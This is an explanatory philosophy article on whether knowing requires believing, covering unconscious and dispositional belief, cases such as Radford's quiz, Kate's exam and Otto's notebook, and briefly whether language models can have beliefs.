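# What counts as believing: knowledge without belief, unconscious belief, and belief in AI systems

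## What is a belief, and what is in dispute?

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. A woman who glances at her desk and takes her coffee mug to be there believes that the mug is on the desk, even if she never thinks about it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that it is the 21st century, and most beliefs are about as mundane. But philosophers disagree about whether a person can know something without believing it, and about whether a state that she cannot notice or report can be one of her beliefs.

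### Belief, and the everyday verb

A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker who accept these sentences share a belief. Philosophers write "p" to stand for any proposition. A person can believe that p, hope that p, doubt it, fear it or want it, and these are different attitudes to the same proposition.

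Belief differs from other attitudes, such as desire, in two ways. First, a belief is mistaken if it is false. Someone who believes that the last train has yet to leave is mistaken if it left ten minutes ago, but someone who only wants it to be still there has not made that sort of mistake. Second, given what they want, people tend to act as if what they believe is true. In *Belief*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it.

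When philosophers say that someone believes something, they imply neither faith nor uncertainty, though the everyday verb often suggests one or the other. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that in English, Urdu, Swahili and many other languages, people often use "I believe that..." to profess something like faith ("I believe that God will provide") and also to signal that they are unsure ("I believe the shop shuts at six"). The debate about knowledge concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls outright belief, which is close to being sure, or to having settled the question. A football supporter who thinks her team will probably win "believes" in a weaker sense that it will win, but she has not settled the question.

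Philosophers have a separate notion, called credence or degree of belief, for how confident someone is. It is a number from 0 (certain that p is false) to 1 (certain that p is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard account, she should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. It is doubtful that outright belief is just high credence. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school.

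### Knowledge and the entailment thesis

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is the case. Knowing Vancouver, or knowing how to ride a bicycle, may be a different kind of knowledge. Knowing who won the election counts, because it means knowing of a particular person that she won.

Nobody can know what is false. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that it is. (Most philosophers treat it as exaggeration when people say they "knew" their team would lose, although it came back and won.) But a true belief is not enough for knowledge. Suppose William flips a coin and, for no reason, feels confident that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know that the coin would land tails.

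The traditional analysis therefore has three parts. A person S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

For S's belief to be justified, S's evidence must support it, but S need not have argued for it. Nearly everyone knows that five plus five is ten, for example, though hardly anyone has tried to prove it.

Most philosophers think that these three conditions are not enough for knowledge either. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a case around the year 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief was true and apparently reasonable, but they were merely lucky. Edmund Gettier gave similar counterexamples to the traditional analysis in 1963, and no repair has won general acceptance since. For the dispute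 about belief, it is enough to say that knowledge is a grasp of the truth that is not accidental. That dispute is about the second condition, belief, which most proposed repairs leave unchanged.

That condition gives the entailment thesis: anyone who knows that p also believes that p. The philosopher Keith Lehrer named it in 1968, and Moon's survey of the arguments, *Knowledge and Belief*, reports that it is widely accepted. The reverse claim, that whoever believes something knows it, is false, as William and his coin show. The thesis rules out any possible case of knowledge without belief, so one clear counterexample, even an invented one, would refute it. This is why so much of the literature consists of brief stories about imaginary people.

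Some everyday denials of belief are not meant literally, so they are not counterexamples to the claim that knowledge requires belief. When people say, "Fred doesn't believe it. He knows it," they mean that Fred doesn't merely believe it. Lehrer compared this with "That is not a house, it is a mansion", which means that the building is not *merely* a house. Similarly, suppose that Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down and says, "I don't believe it." He means that he finds it hard to take in. If he literally didn't believe it, it would be hard to explain why he then phones his insurance company.

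Other cases are harder to dismiss. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel 2011) opens with a scene from a play by Eugene O'Neill in which a son describes his father, who still looks out for a ship that sank three years earlier, though he was the first to hear of the wreck. "He knows, Doctor, he knows – but he won't believe", the son explains. A line in a play is weak evidence, and the son may only mean that his father cannot bear the truth. But the father does not act like someone who believes that the ship is gone, whereas Walter does act like someone who believes that his house is gone, so the reply that works for Walter does not obviously work for the father.

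### Four kinds of belief

Whether the father believes depends partly on what sort of state a belief has to be, and the word covers several.

An *occurrent belief* is a conscious episode of taking something to be true. If Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, he believes it occurrently when a colleague walks in wearing one and the thought comes to him. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, describe this as a consciously endorsed thought and observe that a person has only a handful of such beliefs at any moment and may have none while asleep. Some philosophers prefer to call the episode a judgement and keep the word "belief" for something more lasting. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, for example, contrasts occurrent judgement with dispositional belief and argues that the two can diverge in one person.

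A *dispositional belief*, also called a standing belief, is one that a person holds while she is not thinking of it. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, because it describes what she does in the right circumstances. In the same way, a person who is asleep still believes that 7 + 5 = 12. The entailment thesis can be true only if it is about this kind of belief. As Rose and Schaffer argue, a normal adult has known that 7 + 5 = 12 continuously since early childhood but has thought about it only now and then. If knowledge required occurrent belief, she would stop knowing it whenever she thought about something else.

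A *tacit belief* is a supposed dispositional belief in something the person has never considered. Very few people have considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet nearly all of them would immediately say that he was not. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on indefinitely. It is hard to see how a person could store each of these separately. Perhaps they count as beliefs because she can derive them so quickly from what she has stored. Or perhaps she does not believe them yet and has only a *disposition to believe* them, which is a readiness to form the belief when the question comes up.

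In all these examples the person can say what she believes as soon as someone asks. An *unconscious belief*, as I use the term here, is one that its owner cannot readily notice or acknowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel describe a husband, Tim, whose wife has been having an affair for two years. He has overheard her tell another man on the phone that she loves him. Tim insists, rather too loudly, that his marriage is sound and that she would never cheat. But when she comes home late he is much more anxious than he used to be, and he cannot say why. We could naturally say that Tim believes his wife is unfaithful but cannot admit it to himself. We could also say that he knows it but does not believe it, so he can serve as an example in both disputes.

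There is some disagreement about how to distinguish conscious from unconscious belief. D. H. Finkelstein proposes that a belief is conscious if its owner can express it simply by ascribing it to himself, and unconscious if he cannot. Tim would not meet this condition if he studied his own jumpiness and concluded that he must believe his wife is cheating, because he would be reasoning about himself much as a friend might. *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004), which sets out and criticises this proposal, proposes instead that a belief is conscious only if the person has in fact ascribed it to himself without relying on evidence about his behaviour. This seems to make unconscious every belief that its owner has never ascribed to himself, including many he could easily state. Finkelstein's version better separates Tim from the sleeper who believes that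 7 + 5 = 12, and the arguments about knowledge need that separation.

(The word "implicit" is best handled with care. Some philosophers use it for tacit beliefs. Social psychologists use it for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with what a person consciously endorses.)

### How the questions hang together

The question about knowledge is whether a person who knows that p must believe that p. The question about awareness is whether a state can be a belief if it is out of mind or its owner cannot report it. The answer to the first depends a good deal on the answer to the second, as one short case shows.

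Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history exam. With a minute left, she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she can only guess. The answer is right, and her studying makes it unlikely that this was luck, so we can suppose that she knew it. If believing requires a thought that she consciously endorses, she knew the answer without believing it, and the entailment thesis is false. Rose and Schaffer hold instead that she believed it because the date was in her memory and guided what she wrote, so her case is not a counterexample. One could also deny that Kate knew, on the ground that someone who thinks she is guessing is too unsure to know. But anyone who grants that she knew has to decide whether a state she could not have reported at that moment was a belief.

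That decision requires some view of what believing is, and so of what kind of thing can believe. Three theories dominate the discussion. Representationalism holds that to believe that p is to have a stored inner representation of p that plays a certain causal role, for instance in reasoning and in choosing what to do. Dispositionalism holds that to believe that p is to have a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel as one would if p were true. (Representationalists can also accept dispositional beliefs, in the sense of standing ones, so accepting them does not make someone a dispositionalist.) Interpretationism holds that a system has whatever beliefs the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it.

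None of these definitions mentions human beings. Some philosophers have held that belief requires language, which would exclude infants and dogs, but Mandelbaum and Ballarini judge that most theories allow for belief without language. Machines used to seem less likely believers. On the older view, a thermostat or a chess computer had beliefs only in a derivative sense, unless one held that the right sort of behaviour was enough for belief.

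Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, challenge that view because they produce sentences that would express beliefs if a person uttered them, and their internal representations may be complex enough to satisfy more than one of the theories. The question also has practical consequences. Deception is defined partly by what the deceiver believes, so, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) observe in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, researchers who test a model for deception already presume that it has beliefs.

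## Why do most philosophers hold that knowing requires believing?

According to Buckwalter, Rose and Turri's *Belief through Thick and Thin* (2015), almost all epistemologists accept the entailment thesis, that knowing something requires believing it, and tend to find it about as obvious as the claim that nobody can know what is false. Most arguments for the thesis are short, perhaps because it seems so obvious.

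### The argument from clear cases

Moon thinks that the most influential argument is one that philosophers rarely spell out:

1. In every clear case in which someone knows something, she also clearly believes it.
2. Therefore, knowledge entails belief.

Someone who clearly knows that snow is white also clearly believes that it is white. Similar examples are easy to find, and exceptions are hard to think of at first. But these examples do not prove that knowing requires believing. Everyone who has ever clearly known anything was under 130 years old, and knowing something does not require being under 130. So the argument is best read as an inference to the best explanation, namely that belief is present in all the clear cases because it is part of what knowing is. A critic might reply that seeing, remembering and being told things usually produce both knowledge and belief, so the two would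 nearly always occur together even if neither required the other.

A critic can also attack the premise without finding a case in which belief is clearly absent. If Kate, who wrote "1603" in a panic, clearly knew the date but it is unclear whether she believed it, the premise is false. The thesis might still be true, but this argument would no longer support it.

### Lehrer's proof

In 1968 Keith Lehrer offered something more ambitious, a proof. He was replying to Colin Radford, whose story of a hesitant quiz contestant is the original of Kate's. Suppose that someone has given the correct answer to a question and knows what answer she gave. In outline, the proof then runs:

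1. If she does not believe that p, she does not believe that she knows that p.
2. If she does not believe that she knows that p, she does not know that her answer is correct.
3. If she does not know that her answer is correct, she does not know that p.
4. Therefore, if she does not believe that p, she does not know that p.

Premise 1 is plausible, because if Kate does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, she is unlikely to believe that she knows it. Lehrer granted that someone like Kate "knows the correct answer" in a sense, because she can give it, but he denied that she therefore knows that Elizabeth died in 1603.

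Critics have focused on premise 3. Radford held that his contestant knew the date even though he took himself to be guessing, so Radford would reject this premise. Moon credits the point to Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, and the proof does seem to beg the question against anyone who shares Radford's intuition. Still, there is some reason to accept premise 3. If Kate knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, and knows that she wrote "1603", she seems to need only a moment's thought to work out that her answer is right. But she can do this only if she can use what she knows, and her panic prevents that.

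Premise 2 looks no safer, because it is unclear why lacking a belief about her own knowledge should prevent Kate from knowing that her answer is correct. The natural reply is that she can't know it is correct without believing that it is, but this is the entailment thesis again, applied to a different proposition. Someone who thinks that Kate knows the date without believing it can also say that she knows her answer is correct without believing that it is. So I doubt that the proof should persuade anyone who did not already accept its conclusion.

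### What sounds contradictory, and what sounds redundant

Another kind of evidence comes from how sentences sound. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, gives two arguments of this kind, though his main purpose is to show that knowledge does not require certainty. The simpler one goes as follows:

1. "He knew that snow is white, but he didn't believe that snow is white" sounds contradictory, and so do other sentences of the same form.
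2. The best explanation is that such sentences really are contradictory.
3. Therefore, knowledge entails belief.

It does not matter whether anyone ever says these things. The evidence is how they would strike us if someone did.

Oddity alone is weak evidence, however. "I know that p, but I'm not certain that p" sounds odd too. The sceptic Peter Unger concluded from sentences like this that knowledge requires certainty, and then that we know nothing, because we are never certain enough. Stanley thinks the oddity comes instead from norms that link certainty with assertion, so that someone who admits she is uncertain undermines what she has just asserted. If he is right, a similar explanation might work for belief, so he offers several tests that belief passes and certainty fails.

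| Test | Belief | Being certain |
|---|---|---|
| Speak of someone else | "He knows it, but he doesn't believe it" still sounds contradictory | "He knows it, but he's only fairly certain of it" sounds fine |
| Generalise | "Everything someone knows she believes" sounds trivially true | "Everyone is certain of everything she knows" does not |
| Add it with "in fact" | "I know that Bill came. In fact, I believe he did" sounds pointless | "I know that Bill came. In fact, I'm certain he did" adds something |

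Stanley's other argument uses the "in fact" test. If one claim obviously entails another, adding the second after asserting the first feels redundant. Adding "I believe he did" to "I know that he came" also feels redundant, so knowing probably entails believing.

One problem with Stanley's example is that "I believe" often works as a hedge, like "probably", and it is strange to hedge a claim just after saying that one knows it. Moon's version is in the third person ("He knows the butler did it; in fact, he believes the butler did it") and still sounds redundant, so hedging can't be the whole explanation. A more serious problem is that a remark can sound redundant merely because it states what we would expect. "She ran the whole marathon; in fact, she was tired afterwards" is pointless to say, yet someone could run a marathon without getting tired.

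I think the two arguments are stronger together, because a critic has to explain the contradiction, the redundancy, and why certainty behaves differently. But Stanley accepts that the evidence might show only what our everyday theory of knowledge is, and that philosophers might have grounds for rejecting that theory. Also, not every sentence that attributes knowledge but denies belief sounds contradictory. When the son in O'Neill's play says that his father knows but won't believe, we understand him at once.

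### "I don't believe it, I know it"

Remarks like "I don't believe it, I know it" would count against the thesis that knowing requires believing if people meant them literally, but Lehrer reads the speaker as meaning that she doesn't *merely* believe it. The word "some" helps to explain why people talk this way. Someone can say "I didn't eat some of the cake, I ate all of it", even though anyone who ate all of it also ate some of it.

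If I tell you that Bill ate some of the cake, you will probably conclude that he didn't eat all of it, because if he had, I would have said so. But "some" does not mean "some but not all", since I can add "in fact, he ate all of it" without contradicting myself. I can also say, "He didn't eat *some* of the cake, he ate *all* of it." Taken literally, that would be absurd, since nobody can eat a whole cake without eating some of it, but I am rejecting the suggestion that he left any.

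"Believe" and "know" seem to work in the same way. If someone says only that she believes the shop is shut, we conclude that she doesn't know, because "know" would have been more informative. She can remove that impression by adding "in fact, I know it is." Or she can reject the weaker word by saying "I don't believe it, I know it." Williamson (2020) makes a similar point in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* about someone who can see that it is raining. Saying that she "thinks" it is raining under-describes her situation, just as calling a horse an animal under-describes the horse, but both descriptions are literally true.

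The literal reading of this idiom would also imply that people lack belief in the most ordinary cases of knowledge, such as knowing that a shop is shut. Even Radford and later critics of the belief requirement claim only that belief is missing in special cases, and Moon knows of no professional philosopher who seriously defends the argument from this idiom.

### Challenging what someone has said

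Buckwalter and his co-authors argue from the ways we object to assertions. If a colleague announces that the meeting is off, we can challenge her right to say so with "You don't know that", "That isn't true" or "You don't believe that".

1. Each of these replies challenges the speaker's authority to make the assertion.
2. The best explanation is that people should assert only what they know, and that knowledge entails both truth and belief.
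3. Therefore, knowledge entails belief.

Buckwalter and colleagues reject as needlessly complicated the alternative that three separate rules require speakers to know what they assert, to say what is true and to say what they believe. A single rule requiring truth would not explain all three replies either, because a claim can be true even if the speaker neither knows nor believes it.

This argument can be resisted in two ways. First, "You don't believe that" is normally an accusation of insincerity, while "You don't know that" is an accusation of claiming too much, which a person can do sincerely. If these are different faults, it is not so extravagant to have a separate rule for each. Second, a reply can undermine someone's authority without naming anything that knowledge requires. "You weren't even there" is often an effective challenge, but people know about plenty of events they did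 not attend. It works because someone who wasn't there is less likely to know, and "You don't believe that" might work for the same reason.

(The same three philosophers have a still shorter argument: to know that p is one way of taking p to be true, and taking p to be true is all that belief, in a minimal sense, requires. Critics will say that Kate takes nothing to be true when she guesses. If merely having the date stored in memory counts as taking it to be true, then the argument succeeds, but mostly because of how little it asks of belief.)

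Critics have challenged Lehrer's proof and the argument from clear cases. But Moon says that Stanley's two arguments and the argument from assertion have faced no significant challenge and deserve more attention. That doesn't quite mean they have survived scrutiny, since critics have mostly looked for counterexamples to the thesis that knowing requires believing. This is a sensible strategy, because one good counterexample would defeat every argument for the thesis.

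### Keeping the thesis without the traditional analysis

Philosophers can accept the entailment thesis without accepting the traditional analysis, in which belief is one of the three conditions for knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson keeps the thesis but rejects any analysis of knowledge as true belief plus something else. In *Knowledge and belief*, Williamson (2015) compares knowledge with the colour crimson. Everything crimson is red, but the equation "crimson = red + Y" is useless because only being crimson will do for Y. Similarly, all knowledge could be belief even if nobody can say, without circularity, what has to be added to belief to make it knowledge.

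The thesis that knowing requires believing is compatible with Williamson's "knowledge-first" approach. He supports the thesis by explaining belief in terms of knowledge, where most philosophers have tried to do the reverse. On this account, to believe that p is to be disposed to treat p as people treat what they know, mainly by relying on it in deciding what to do. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed takes another route, just as a driver who knows that it is closed would. Anyone who knows that p is disposed to treat p in this way, so anyone who knows that p believes it.

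The argument depends on whether everyone who knows something is disposed to treat it as known. Kate treats "1603" as a guess, so if she knows the date, she seems to know it without treating it as known. A defender of the argument could reply that she has the disposition but panic is keeping it from showing, or that she does not know the date.

Another of Williamson's arguments deals directly with a case like Kate's. Kerry once read a good history of China and has forgotten doing so. In a quiz, answers about Chinese history come into her head. She thinks they are random guesses, but they come from the book and are all correct. One might say that she unconsciously knows these things without believing them. Terry's story is the same, except that his book was full of mistakes, so his answers are all wrong. Terry can't know them, because they are false. Williamson argues that if Kerry unconsciously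 knows her answers, then Terry unconsciously believes his. But Kerry is no less sincere than Terry, so she must unconsciously believe hers as well.

This is a good challenge to anyone who credits Kerry with knowledge, because they have to say what state Terry is in. They could answer that Terry has misinformation stored in his memory, but that storing it is not the same as believing it. The argument would then fail, because Kerry could have correct information, and even knowledge, without belief. Williamson himself concludes only that the thesis is "a good working hypothesis".

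*A Causal Exclusion Problem for Knowledge-First Epistemology* (2025) raises a difficulty for combining these views. If a woman's knowledge that the glass contains water explains why she drinks from it, and that knowledge is not made up of belief and other things, her belief seems to have nothing left to explain. The article argues that beliefs would then have no effects in cases of knowledge, and that there might be no reason to suppose they exist there. This is a problem for Williamson's package, not for the entailment thesis alone. On the traditional analysis, belief is part of knowledge, so the two need not compete to explain her action.

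### If belief is weak

So far "belief" has meant outright belief. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that the everyday notion is much less demanding, and that believing something only requires thinking it likely. We can say that Mary believes it's raining but isn't sure, without making her sound irrational. Also, "Mary doesn't think it will rain" normally means that she thinks it won't. Weak verbs such as "want" work the same way ("John doesn't want to exercise"), but stronger ones such as "need" and "be sure" do not. A football fan who is asked which team she believes will win the league can even name one she gives less than a 50% chance, as long as she thinks every other team is less likely to win.

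If this is right, the thesis is easier to defend. Unger described a student who fumbles and then says, without confidence, that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. The examiner allows that he knew it. It is doubtful that the student believes this outright, but he presumably thinks 1066 likelier than any other year, and on the weak view that may be enough for belief. The weak view would help with Kate only if she also thinks 1603 likelier than any other year. If every year seems equally likely to her, she does not believe even weakly that the answer is 1603.

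This defence weakens the thesis, which no longer implies that people who know something have settled the question in their own minds. That implication was the claim in dispute. There are also reasons to doubt that belief is always weak. The lottery player has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, but she still regards the matter as open. Williamson argues that if the ticket wins, she was not mistaken about anything. But if thinking something likely were enough for believing it, she would have believed that her ticket would lose, and she would have been mistaken. Williamson thinks that "believe" varies with context, and that a preacher who tells his congregation to believe that Jesus can save them is not asking them to think it likely. Clarke's *Strong Belief is Ordinary* also rejects the claim that belief is weak and criticises the linguistic tests used to support it.

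The choice between weak and outright belief also matters for a puzzle in the logic of knowledge. *Should knowledge entail belief?* combines the entailment thesis with three other assumptions: that people always know when they do not know something, that their beliefs are consistent, and that they believe they know whatever they believe. Let Kp stand for "she knows that p" and Bp for "she believes that p", and suppose that she believes p without knowing it.

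1. She does not know that p, so she knows that she does not: K(not-Kp).
2. By the entailment thesis, she believes that she does not know it: B(not-Kp).
3. But she believes that p, so she believes that she knows it: B(Kp).

Her beliefs are now inconsistent, which the assumptions rule out. The assumptions therefore imply that nobody can believe something without knowing it, which would make false belief impossible. People do have false beliefs, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. If belief is weak, the obvious assumption to reject is that whoever believes something believes that she knows it, since the football fan doesn't think that she knows who will win the league. If belief is outright, it is more natural to deny that people always know when they don't know something. Someone who wrongly believes that the last train hasn't left yet doesn't realize that she doesn't know this.

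## Can someone know something without believing it?

In the early 1950s A. D. Woozley challenged the idea that knowing requires being sure. If it did, he remarked, examiners had credited many nervous candidates in oral exams with knowledge they did not have. In 1966 Colin Radford turned the remark into a story meant to show that knowing does not require believing. In most of the later literature, philosophers either defend that story or try to improve on it.

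### Jean's quiz

Tom offers to quiz Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean says sincerely that he doesn't know any, but reluctantly agrees. He hesitates, needs prompting, and is fairly sure his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. When Tom tells him this, Jean says he might have picked it up "on a Shakespeare course or somewhere". He vaguely recalls learning some English history at school, and in fact he did.

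Radford holds that Jean knew, at least during the quiz, that Elizabeth died in 1603, and that he did not believe it. His argument for the first claim, which Moon summarises, runs roughly as follows:

1. Jean's right answers are no fluke, so he must once have learned these dates.
2. He can still produce them, so he has not forgotten them.
3. Therefore, he remembers them.
4. Anyone who remembers that something is so knows that it is so.
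5. Therefore, Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603.

The first two steps look safe, since someone with no information would be very lucky to get five such answers right. The problem is the meaning of "remembers". Radford later explained that "Jean remembers" means that Jean can give the right answers and gives them because he once learned them. Remembering in that sense may not be enough for knowing. Suppose a novelist writes a scene about a great fire in her home town in 1911. She thinks she made it up, but she once read about the real fire and has forgotten doing so. She has written something true because she once learned it, yet it would be strange to say that she knows there was a fire in 1911. A more demanding sense of "remembers" could make step 4 safe, but then it would no longer be obvious that Jean remembers.

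Radford argued much less for the claim that Jean lacks belief. Ambardekar observes in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* that Radford presumably thought Jean's behaviour made this plain.

### Does Jean know?

Most early defenders of the entailment thesis, including Lehrer, agreed with Radford that Jean lacks the relevant belief, and concluded that he doesn't know the date. But someone who shares Radford's intuition that Jean does know it will want a reason to deny this other than his lack of belief.

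Ambardekar argues against crediting Jean with knowledge, whether or not he has good grounds for his doubts. If he has, they undermine whatever support his memory gives to "1603", so he doesn't know. If he hasn't, he is being irrational. This may be a symptom of a deeper fault in how he handles information, which would also make it hard to credit him with knowledge.

The first half of the dilemma fits Jean well. As far as he can tell, he never studied the subject, so he has an excellent reason to distrust any date that comes to mind. The second half is weaker, because it would apply to someone like Kate. She has every reason to trust her memory of the date and loses confidence only because a teacher has announced that time is nearly up, and her brief panic is not much evidence of a deeper fault.

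David Armstrong responded to Radford in 1969 by declining to rule on the case. In his view it was too unclear to test an analysis of knowledge, and philosophers should first build a theory of knowledge and belief on better evidence and then see what the theory implies about Jean. Radford replied in 1988 that perhaps the case is clear, and that his critics couldn't see this because they had learned the traditional analysis from too narrow a range of examples. If so, people who never learned the analysis should be more willing to separate knowledge from belief. (In the first surveys most of them did say that Kate knew the date, and only a minority said that she believed it.)

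Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel answer Armstrong differently, arguing that unclear cases can also be evidence. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one predicts that some people will clearly know something while it is unclear whether they believe it. Finding such people would favour that theory. This seems right, and it means that a defender of the entailment thesis cannot set a case aside merely because it is doubtful that the person believes. She must also show that the knowledge is doubtful. She can probably do this with Jean, but the later cases are harder for her because they were designed to make the knowledge more secure.

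### Kate and the packed glass

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel replace Jean with Kate, whose mind goes blank on a date in the last minute of her history exam. She had gone over the date many times and recited it to a friend only a few hours earlier.

Rose and Schaffer accept that the examinee knows the date, and argue that she believes it too. They found only two earlier philosophers who held this view. L. Jonathan Cohen suggested that we deny the belief because we look only at how she behaves in the moment, when we should look at a longer stretch of time. Armstrong suggested that the examinee might hold two conflicting beliefs, that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that Elizabeth didn't, and that we mistake the presence of the second for the absence of the first.

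Rose and Schaffer rely instead on the point that a disposition can be *masked*, or kept from showing without being removed. A fragile glass wrapped in careful packing won't break when struck, though it is as fragile as ever. This is a counterexample to the simple conditional philosophers once used to explain fragility, that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. They explained belief similarly, saying that a person dispositionally believes that p if she would consciously endorse p when the question came up. Kate fails this test for believing that Elizabeth died in 1603, because the question has come up and she endorses nothing, but Rose and Schaffer think that she has the belief and her panic masks it.

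They also credit her with the belief because the date is still in her memory and because it guided her answer. A moment's panic presumably doesn't erase what she learned in hours of study, and she will probably recall the date easily later that day.

It is much less clear that this reply works for Jean, as a comparison shows.

| | The glass | Kate | Jean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should set off the disposition | A blow | The exam question | Tom's question |
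| What should then happen | It breaks | She consciously accepts that the year was 1603 | He consciously accepts that the year was 1603 |
| What prevents this | The packing | Panic | His conviction that he never learned any English history |
| What happens without the obstacle | It breaks when struck | She recalls the date | He accepts the date, though perhaps only because he has learned something new |

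Jean is neither upset nor hurried. If he fails to endorse "1603", it is because of his opinion about his own education, which he has presumably held for years and which makes it reasonable for him to regard the answer as a guess. Such a settled opinion seems less like something that masks an existing disposition and more like part of what determines which dispositions he has. Reminding him of the school lessons can remove this opinion, but it also gives him a reason to trust his answer. If he then accepts the date, he may be forming the belief for the first time, in which case he previously had only a disposition to believe it.

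A defender could still rely on the other two reasons, since Jean has also stored the date and is also guided by it when he answers. But the novelist has stored information about the fire and it guides what she writes, and she doesn't seem to believe the fire happened. So storage and guidance may not be enough for belief without some readiness to accept the information as true. Kate has this readiness when she is calm, but Jean seems to lack it.

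So there is less reason to say that Jean believes the date than that Kate does, and also less reason to say that Jean knows it. This is awkward for Radford's side, because a counterexample needs someone who clearly knows something without believing it, and moving from Jean to Kate strengthens the case for both knowledge and belief.

### Knowing as a capacity, believing as a tendency

David Annis complained in 1977 that philosophers who attacked the entailment thesis had offered no other account of how knowledge and belief are related, and that people seldom give up an entrenched view until they have a replacement. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take the complaint seriously and suggest an alternative, which they call the *capacity-tendency account*.

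The idea comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle thought that "know" and "believe" both describe dispositions, of very different types. "Know" is a capacity verb, which we use of people who can get things right, while "believe" is a tendency verb and doesn't imply that they can. In 1973 Joseph Margolis added a claim Ryle had not made, that a person could have the capacity without the tendency. For Margolis, knowing involves being able to give the right information in the right way, while believing involves being likely to perform appropriately when the occasion arises.

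Someone can have the capacity to do something without tending to do it. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air, and so know how to do it, even though she drops them on most attempts. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that a person may similarly know something because she can use the information to guide what she says and does, but use it too inconsistently to count as believing it.

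On this account, Kate knows the date because her studying left her able to produce it, and she does produce it. Whether she believes it is less certain. For a minute she has no tendency to treat 1603 as the right year. But tendencies survive lapses, just as a man who is late once in ten years still tends to be punctual, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel allow that Kate may lack the tendency only briefly. Both pairs of authors think that she has the information, that it probably guided her answer, and that she could not use it normally under pressure. They disagree about whether that amounts to believing.

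The account does better with a second character, Juliet, a university professor who is prejudiced against student athletes. She calls on them less often than on other students and interprets their comments less charitably. When two soccer players visit her office, she patiently explains the basics of the course and misses the intelligence behind their questions. She then launches into a high-level discussion with the next two visitors, students who play no sport. She is surprised when one of the soccer players writes the best essay in the class. Yet Juliet rejects all forms of prejudice and says openly that athletes are just as capable. She also has good evidence for this. In a study her department chair has just finished, athletes and non-athletes did equally well in their philosophy classes, and when she checked her own records, she found that the athletes had done better on average.

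Juliet can cite the evidence that her athletes are as capable as her other students, defend that conclusion and, with effort, act on it, so she has the capacity. But she persistently treats athletes as less able, so she lacks much of the tendency. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel conclude that she knows her athletes are equally capable, but that her belief is at best borderline, or "in-between".

Rose and Schaffer see in Juliet an enduring conflict between standing beliefs rather than a masked belief. They find it unclear whether she believes that the athletes are equally capable, and unclear whether she knows it. Their doubt about her knowledge is understandable, because if the next good essay from an athlete surprises Juliet despite her own records, perhaps she has not fully taken in what they show. But it would be odd to tell her chair that Juliet doesn't know the result of the study, and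 almost as odd to say that she doesn't know it is true.

Other philosophers avoid the conflict by treating belief as what a person endorses on reflection. Tamar Gendler, for example, reserves "belief" for this and calls the automatic responses that run against it "aliefs". On her account, Juliet believes that the athletes are equally capable and alieves that they are not, so she does believe what she knows. This makes Juliet's case consistent with the entailment thesis, but it makes Kate's case more difficult, because Kate endorses nothing on reflection. Rose and Schaffer's standard, information in memory that is available for endorsement, seems to fit Kate, but its implications for Juliet are less clear. A defender of the thesis would want one notion of belief that handles both cases, and neither proposal obviously provides it.

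The capacity-tendency account has its own problem, because "able to get it right" covers too much. Most adults can work out that 17 times 23 is 391, but few already know it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel partly address this by saying that it is *as though* knowing required having the information stored somewhere and available for use. They are reluctant to rely on this idea because they distrust the picture of the mind as a storehouse.

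### Otto's notebook

If knowing only requires that the right information be stored and available, it might not have to be stored in the head. Farkas (2015) argues that it doesn't in *Belief may not be a necessary condition for knowledge*, using a character that Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998. Otto has severe memory loss and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and sets off. Inga has a normal memory and recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then so did Otto before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

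Farkas thinks that Otto has a better claim to know the museum's address than to believe it. She argues this partly from how we talk. If someone asks whether you know a friend's phone number, you may well say "sure" while reaching for your phone, but if they asked whether you had any beliefs about the number, you might not know what to say. She also draws on Edward Craig's proposal that we have the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants. Otto is a reliable informant about the address as long as he keeps his notebook up to date and takes his entries from good sources.

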